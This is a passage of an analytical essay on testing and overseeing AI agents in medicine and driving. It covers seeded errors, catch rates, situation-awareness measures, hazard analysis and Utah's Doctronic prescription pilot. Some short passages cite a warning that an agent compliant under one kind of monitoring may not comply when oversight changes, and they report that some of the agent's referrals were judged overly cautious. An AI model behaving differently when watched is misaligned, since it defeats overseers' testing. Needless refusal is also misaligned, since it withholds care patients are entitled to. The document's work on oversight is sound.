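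The user-in-charge still has duties, such as insuring the car and staying fit to drive. The car may also signal for that person to take over, and the immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out. This resembles the autopilot rule that Elish criticised, except that the signal must leave enough time to prepare and the car must be able to deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. For cars without a user-in-charge, such as taxis, a licensed operator takes on the oversight duties.

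The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information they require. Companies may not use marketing that could confuse people into thinking a car can drive itself when the government hasn't authorised it to. The US road-safety regulator had similarly criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that drivers are not in control.

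None of this would have protected McGee, because a car that needs constant supervision can't get the authorisation. The Act distinguishes cars that a person must watch from cars that nobody has to watch, and leaves the driver responsible for the first kind. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has tested it yet. A similar rule for hospitals would make a developer who advertises an agent as autonomous responsible for its orders.

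### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, surveys 41 policies from various countries. Some banned decisions made solely by a machine, others required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that most such policies rest on a mistaken assumption, because he found little evidence that people can provide the oversight required.

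He argues that such a rule is harmful if people can't provide the oversight it requires. A government can adopt a flawed algorithm and cite an official's review of each decision as a safeguard, which makes the algorithm look acceptable without improving it. When something goes wrong, the official serves as a "moral crumple zone" whom the agency and the vendor can blame.

This objection fits the US exemption for clinical software well, because the physician's opportunity to review is part of why the FDA doesn't examine the product. It fits the Product Liability Directive less well, because a reviewer's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes.

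Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why the decision is suitable for one. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would need evidence that people can oversee that algorithm effectively. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after a democratic process had approved it. If studies showed that caseworkers couldn't recognise the algorithm's errors, the agency would have to find another safeguard or give up the project.

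One reply is that human review is rarely the only safeguard. The AI Act also requires providers to manage risks, test accuracy and keep records, so the overseer isn't supposed to make up for a bad system's flaws alone. The text does require this, but a deployer short of money may still rely on the overseer to compensate for weak testing. Laux and Ruschemeier concede more to Green. They want the technical standards under Article 14 to refer to the latest research on automation bias, and they read the article as requiring measures that reduce it. If regulators adopted that reading, a provider could no longer comply by adding a reviewer and a warning label.

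Counting the errors a person catches also misses other things that person can do. A patient can ask a physician to reconsider a decision, and a physician can refuse to follow an agent in a case its designers never imagined. Green's proposal allows for this, since it would keep reviewers wherever there is evidence that they help. But evidence from ordinary cases is of little use for judging rare ones, so strictly requiring proof could remove a safeguard that is needed only once in ten thousand cases.

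Public approval also has problems. A city council can debate an algorithm for welfare payments over several months, but a private hospital has no electorate, and an army won't publish how it selects targets. A council can also approve a bad system after reading a vendor's study, and its approval would make the system look more legitimate. These are reasons to have a different body give approval, such as a medical regulator or a parliamentary committee that can read secret documents. They aren't reasons to reject Green's central demand that anyone who relies on human reviewers should first have evidence that the reviewers can do the job. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA exemption expressly requires measuring what share of a system's errors reviewers catch.

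## How should an agent and its operators be tested together?

To find out what share of an agent's errors reviewers catch, a deployer has to test the agent and the reviewers together. If e is the agent's error rate and c is the catch rate, then

errors that get through = e × (1 − c)

Suppose a hospital's agent gets 5 percent of its drug orders wrong and pharmacists catch 80 percent of those errors, so 1 percent of its orders reach patients with an error. A new version gets only 1 percent wrong, but the pharmacists see so few mistakes that they look less closely and catch only 30 percent of them, so 0.7 percent of orders reach patients with an error. The developer can truthfully advertise 80 percent fewer errors, even though patients receive only 30 percent fewer wrong orders. If the hospital uses the new version for twice as many orders, more wrong orders reach patients than before.

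The formula leaves out the errors reviewers introduce by changing correct orders. If the pharmacists wrongly changed 0.5 percent of the correct orders, the total error rate with the new version would be about 1.2 percent, compared with 1.0 percent if nobody reviewed its orders. The formula also counts all errors equally, so the hospital should repeat the calculation for errors that could kill a patient.

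Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "evaluation deception" to describe results that are valid in a narrow test but that people read as evidence of broader safety. For example, people may learn little from an accuracy score about what happens when users rely on a system too much or when conditions change. Kasneci and Kasneci argue from earlier research and present no new data, but the drug-order example shows how large the gap between test results and broader safety can be.

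A hospital could have other pharmacists recheck finished orders to measure directly how often errors get through. But it would need to recheck about 15,000 orders from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 1.0 to 0.7 percent. The catch rate is easier to measure, because the hospital can plant errors instead of waiting for them.

### Seeded errors

Seeded errors are mistakes that testers put among an agent's outputs to see whether reviewers notice them. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. The X-ray machine inserts an image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that the weapon was not real.

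In a hospital, testers could plant errors in orders for invented patients. The pharmacy system has to block these orders even if every reviewer approves them. Someone outside the test should keep a list of the orders and check each day that none has ended up in a real patient's record. The screen should reveal that the error was planted as soon as the pharmacist has decided, so that nobody phones a physician about a patient who doesn't exist. Testers should stop planting errors when the ward is overloaded, because each one takes time away from a real patient.

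If pharmacists catch 60 out of 60 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be near 5 percent, since people who miss one error in 20 have about a 5 percent chance of catching 60 in a row. Showing that they miss fewer than 1 percent would take about 300 planted errors without a miss. Large changes take far fewer planted errors to detect. With 20 for each version of the agent, the hospital would usually notice if the catch rate fell from 80 to 30 percent.

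These numbers apply only to the group as a whole and to the kind of error planted. Sixty errors shared among ten pharmacists are only six each, too few to judge any one pharmacist. If all 60 are wrong doses, the test can't show whether the pharmacists would notice a drug ordered for the wrong patient. Errors the agent has actually made are good ones to plant.

Planted errors also need to be rare. People miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, so a test with frequent errors would overstate how many reviewers catch in real work. In the physician trials with planted errors, half of the cases contained wrong advice, a rate no hospital would tolerate from a working agent. If a pharmacist reviews 300 orders a shift and 3 are wrong, adding one planted error per shift raises the error rate only from 1 to about 1.3 percent. Planting 60 errors at that pace would take 60 shifts,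 or about a month for three pharmacists.

### Knowing that it is a test

Staff who know that the hospital plants errors may check more carefully than usual. The hospital should still tell them, because testing them secretly could lose their trust, but it needn't say when it will plant the errors. If it keeps planting errors indefinitely, the extra care is a benefit and the measured catch rate reflects normal work. If it stops after a month, staff may relax, and the measured rate would then be higher than their normal rate.

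A one-day exercise is more misleading because a pharmacist in a simulator expects trouble, has no backlog and has probably slept well. These conditions can make the pharmacist more attentive than at work, but knowing that no patient will suffer can have the opposite effect. Hiding the purpose of the exercise doesn't fully solve the problem, since participants may still doubt that the danger is real, as the students in Georgia Tech's evacuation experiment may have done.

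Testers can check for such effects by comparing how often reviewers catch planted errors with how often they catch real ones. If reviewers caught 80 percent of the planted errors but a later audit shows they caught only half of the real ones, the planted errors were too easy to spot or the reviewers had learned to recognise them.

The agent may also behave differently in a test than on the ward. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a model that complies under one kind of oversight may not comply when its tools, incentives or monitoring change. Testers should therefore give the agent the tools and permissions it will have on the ward, and use controls outside the model to block dangerous actions.

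### Why did they miss it?

A low catch rate doesn't reveal whether reviewers lacked information, time or suspicion. Researchers have separate measures for these, each with its own weakness.

The best-supported test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The tester freezes a simulation without warning, hides the display and asks the operator what was happening and what would come next. FleetScape's researchers paused their drone missions in this way. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) studied people working beside a robot. At three points, the researchers paused the robot, whited out the participant's headset display and asked three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings. At one point, the surroundings included a remote-controlled car crossing the robot's path.

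*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and found 38 measurement tools. SAGAT had the most evidence that it measures what it should, though users had practical difficulties with it. Most of the other tools had little evidence of any kind.

Testers can't pause a busy ward or a road to question the operator. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* describes an alternative that asks questions while the work continues, but answering them takes attention the operator may not have. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) argues that working robots need a passive measure, preferably one that doesn't require people to wear sensors. Eye tracking is less intrusive than questions, but it mainly measures perception. It can show that a nurse looked at a blood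 pressure reading, but not that she understood what it meant.

When freezes are frequent, people can also learn what to memorise. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), participants played a simulated reconnaissance mission with an AI agent and answered 48 questions over 12 freezes, such as where each player was. After a few freezes, a participant might start memorising positions to answer well, and focus less on the mission.

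People's stated trust in a system may not match what they do. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* identifies a 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues as the most widely used trust questionnaire. It asks people how far they agree with statements such as "The system is reliable". *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* used the checklist and also measured behaviour, using the share of the automated aid's alarms that each screener confirmed and the share of its all-clears that each screener accepted.

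*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study in which stated trust and behaviour agreed closely and others in which they differed considerably. A deployer should therefore record both, and should separate cases when the agent was right from cases when it was wrong. A baggage screener who accepts 95 percent of an aid's all-clears has well-calibrated trust if the 5 percent they reject are the bags in which the aid missed a knife, but there is a serious problem if those bags are harmless, because the screener is then overruling the aid only when it is right.

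Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate demands such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, participants filled it in once, after the last round. A single rating at the end can fail to reflect two frantic minutes in a quiet hour, which may be when the operator missed the error. A low score is also ambiguous, because it can mean the work is manageable or the operator is too bored to pay attention.

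Time to intervene should be measured from when the operator could first have seen the problem to when the correction takes effect. An average is misleading if it includes only the operators who responded. In an exercise with a 30-second limit, 12 of 20 operators might respond in 18 seconds on average while the other 8 never notice the problem. The average looks safe even though 40 percent of the operators failed. A better measure is the share of all operators who correct the problem within the limit.

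Testers can estimate coordination effort by counting messages, phone calls and repeated questions. But less talk isn't always better. Air traffic controllers say less to colleagues they know well, but a junior nurse may say little because she doesn't dare to question an order. Testers have to listen to some of the conversations to tell why people are saying little.

### Looking for hazards first

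Before these tests begin, the deployer needs to know which failures to test for. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to identify such failures. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control over the whole system, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who can direct whom and what information comes back. For each action, they consider whether harm could result from taking it, not taking it, taking it at the wrong time, or stopping it too early or too late. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could happen and what would prevent it.

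In January 2026, for example, Utah let the company Doctronic begin testing an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) predicts that it will become one of the first autonomous agents in medicine deployed at scale. Under the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the patient answers the agent's questions, and the agent renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician. Pharmacists can also refer any renewal to a physician, and the state can end the pilot.

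One unsafe control action would be renewing spironolactone, a heart and blood pressure drug on the pilot's list, for 90 days while the patient's kidneys are failing. The drug can then raise blood potassium enough to stop the heart.

In an invented scenario, the agent asks a patient whether he has had the recommended blood test. He truthfully answers yes, but nobody has told him that the result was bad. The agent finds nothing wrong with his answers, the physician reviews the renewal using the information the agent gathered, and the pharmacist sees a valid renewal. The patient still gets the drug, even though everyone followed the procedure.

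A rule could prevent this by requiring the agent to obtain the result itself, with its date, or send the case to a physician who can. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined a similar question about the real pilot, whether it should depend on access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, later listed improved requirements for health records among the changes to the pilot.

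The analysis should also cover refusing a renewal, which could leave a patient who needs a blood thinner unprotected against a stroke. Passing every doubtful case to a busy physician therefore isn't automatically safe. STPA can help identify the hazards of both renewing and refusing, but it can't be used to estimate how often either will occur. It also depends on the analysts, who may overlook hazards such as a patient never hearing about his result.

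### From simulation to limited authority

After the hazard analysis, a deployer can give the agent more authority in stages, each testing something the earlier ones could not.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the stage can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with real crews | Works on invented cases | Catch rate, awareness and response times in rare emergencies | How people behave when the danger is real |
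| Silent running | Works on live data, but staff don't see the output | The agent's error rate on real cases | Whether reviewers catch the errors |
| Advice only | Proposes actions to staff, who decide | How reviewers treat its real proposals | What happens when it acts without waiting |
| Limited authority | Acts alone within a narrow operating envelope | How many errors get through | Harms too rare to have occurred yet |

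A simulation should include the conditions that make the work hard. If only one pharmacist covers the night shift, the simulation should have one pharmacist handle the orders while the phone rings and the laboratory connection is down. In Google's test of g-AMIE, actors played the patients and the reviewers had no special training, so a hospital would have to repeat the test with its own trained staff.

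Silent running is common in medicine, but its quality varies. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that researchers who reviewed such trials found no formal guidelines for them. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, while others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Clinical Leader (2026) describes a four-phase plan for clinical AI that begins with either silent running or tests on past records. Tests on past records are cheaper, but they won't reveal problems with live data, such as a laboratory feed that is 12 hours late.

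Silent running is also less informative for an agent than for a program that only predicts. An agent's first order changes the patient's condition, which affects what the agent should order next. If nobody carries out the first order, the rest of the agent's plan assumes a change that didn't happen.

The deployer should set criteria for withdrawing the agent before giving it any authority, because staff who have come to depend on it will be tempted to excuse bad results. A hospital could return the agent to an advisory role if an audit finds that more than 1 percent of its orders reach patients with an error, if reviewers catch fewer than 60 percent of planted errors, or if one patient is seriously harmed. The hospital also needs enough trained staff to do the work by hand on the day the agent is withdrawn.

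### Results from Utah

The Doctronic pilot follows the later stages of this sequence. Under the agreement, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The agent can't start new prescriptions, change doses or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

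Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a drug someone has taken for years, so the study was a weak substitute for testing renewals.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. The agent passed the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, who considered 31 percent of these referrals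 overly cautious.

About three months into the pilot, no one had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. According to the state's slides, physicians agreed with the agent as often as with each other, and the pilot dropped one drug from its list.

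These results are encouraging but leave the main safety question open. A physician who relies on the information the agent gathered will miss whatever it failed to ask about, so the two can agree and both be wrong. The 97 percent approval rate is also generous, because only disagreements went to a second physician, whose opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

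A small pilot with no serious incidents also proves little. Even if all 250 patients in the first phase avoided serious harm, the true rate of such harm could be as high as 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Some harms from a wrong renewal may take months to appear.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that every renewal needs a clinical reassessment and objected that nobody had consulted the board (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). State officials refused, saying the pilot was already safe because a physician was reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Whether that review makes the pilot safe depends on how many of the agent's errors the physicians catch, which the five-month results don't report. Test cases planted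 among the renewals, such as a patient whose kidneys are failing, could have been used to measure this.

Officials wrote that the pilot would enter its second phase only after showing consistent safety in the first, and seven months after launch it was still in the first. But the agreement lists only what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, and gives no figure the agent must reach. It would be easier to judge whether the pilot deserved to advance if the state had published one beforehand.

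Accounts of the second phase also differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10 percent of cases, not all of them. If 10 of 1,000 renewals were wrong, a 10 percent sample would contain about one of them. Later review can still help with drugs that do harm slowly, because a physician can phone the patient before much harm is done, but only if someone reviews that patient's case.

Utah has since authorised three more clinical pilots. In one, for acne treatment, two physicians review every prescription at first. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the first stage covers 100 patients and the second 400, and that the company must report any harm to the state within 24 hours. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state also announced a network of independent evaluators. This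 addresses one of the main weaknesses of the first pilot's data.

### Monitoring after launch

An agent that passed every stage can still get worse without any change to its software, which is called drift. For example, a laboratory may start reporting a result in different units, or the hospital may open a children's ward. Regular audits can detect drift before it injures many people. A hospital could recheck 200 random orders a week and investigate whenever it finds five or more errors. If 0.7 percent of orders are wrong, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in 70 weeks. If the error rate triples, the hospital will usually notice within two or three weeks.

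Near misses, errors that somebody caught in time, show where the agent fails before a patient is hurt. But reports may rise only because staff have become more willing to file them, so the hospital should compare the reports with its audits.

Override rates are easy to collect, but the same low rate can hide very different results, as two invented wards show:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error rate | 1% | 5% |
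| Wrong orders that reviewers override | 30% | 10% |
| Sound orders that reviewers override | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Override rate for all orders | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Errors that get through | 0.7% | 4.5% |

A manager who saw only the override rate would consider the wards equally safe, though six times as many errors get through in Ward B. An audit of 1,000 finished orders would find about 7 errors in Ward A and 45 in Ward B. If 60 errors were planted in each ward, reviewers would catch about 18 in Ward A and 6 in Ward B, which would show that Ward B's reviewers are part of its problem.

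An update can change the agent's error rate. It can also change the share of errors that reviewers catch, because they may keep checking the places where the old version failed. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", where a vendor may be able to change a tool significantly after an organisation has adopted it, with less scrutiny than the tool faced at first.

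Doctronic's plans include two changes, either of which would make the agent's earlier results a poor guide to the new version. One of its founders said the company could tune the agent to approve more renewals, after physicians judged some of its referrals overly cautious. Those referrals made up about 9 percent of all requests, so patients would benefit from fewer of them. But a lower threshold for approval could also let through some cases that the agent was right to refer. The company also hopes to add more drugs.

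After a major update, a deployer could restrict the agent to giving advice again, retest it on every case that earlier versions got wrong, and plant a new set of errors. Repeating this for each small update would be impractical if the developer releases one every week. The deployer could instead keep a fixed version for several months and install only urgent repairs in between. Patients would then wait longer for other improvements.

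### Cost and the case for learning in the field

Planting errors takes little staff time once the system exists. Sixty errors at two minutes each take two hours of reviewers' time. Rechecking 200 orders a week at three minutes each takes ten hours, or about a quarter of a full-time pharmacist's week. Simulations with whole crews take more staff time because others have to cover their shifts. A large hospital can probably do all of this itself, but a small clinic would need to share the work with others or rely on an outside evaluator.

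A stronger objection is that we learn more from real use than from any test. Testers can't anticipate every way patients describe their symptoms or every combination of drugs they take. Delaying deployment also harms patients. In its application, Doctronic pointed out that all but five of Utah's counties are at least partly short of primary care physicians, and that patients who can't renew a prescription may stop taking a drug they need.

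Whether a trial is worth the delay depends on how likely it is to find a serious flaw. If a three-month trial delays an agent that would prevent two serious injuries a month, the delay leads to six more injuries. If the trial has a 10 percent chance of exposing a flaw that would otherwise injure 100 people before anyone traced the cause, it prevents ten injuries on average and is worth doing. At a 5 percent chance, it prevents only five, and the hospital would do better to start sooner and monitor closely.

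But field data contain only the errors that someone finds, as hospitals learned from the Epic Sepsis Model. Emergencies are also too rare to learn from quickly. A fire service might wait years for a drone fleet to lose its satellite signal during a real fire, but it can simulate the loss ten times in an afternoon. The case for starting early is therefore strongest when errors are frequent, easy to notice and easy to undo, as with an agent that moves free ambulances around a city. It is much weaker for an agent that handles a drug that can kill with one wrong dose.
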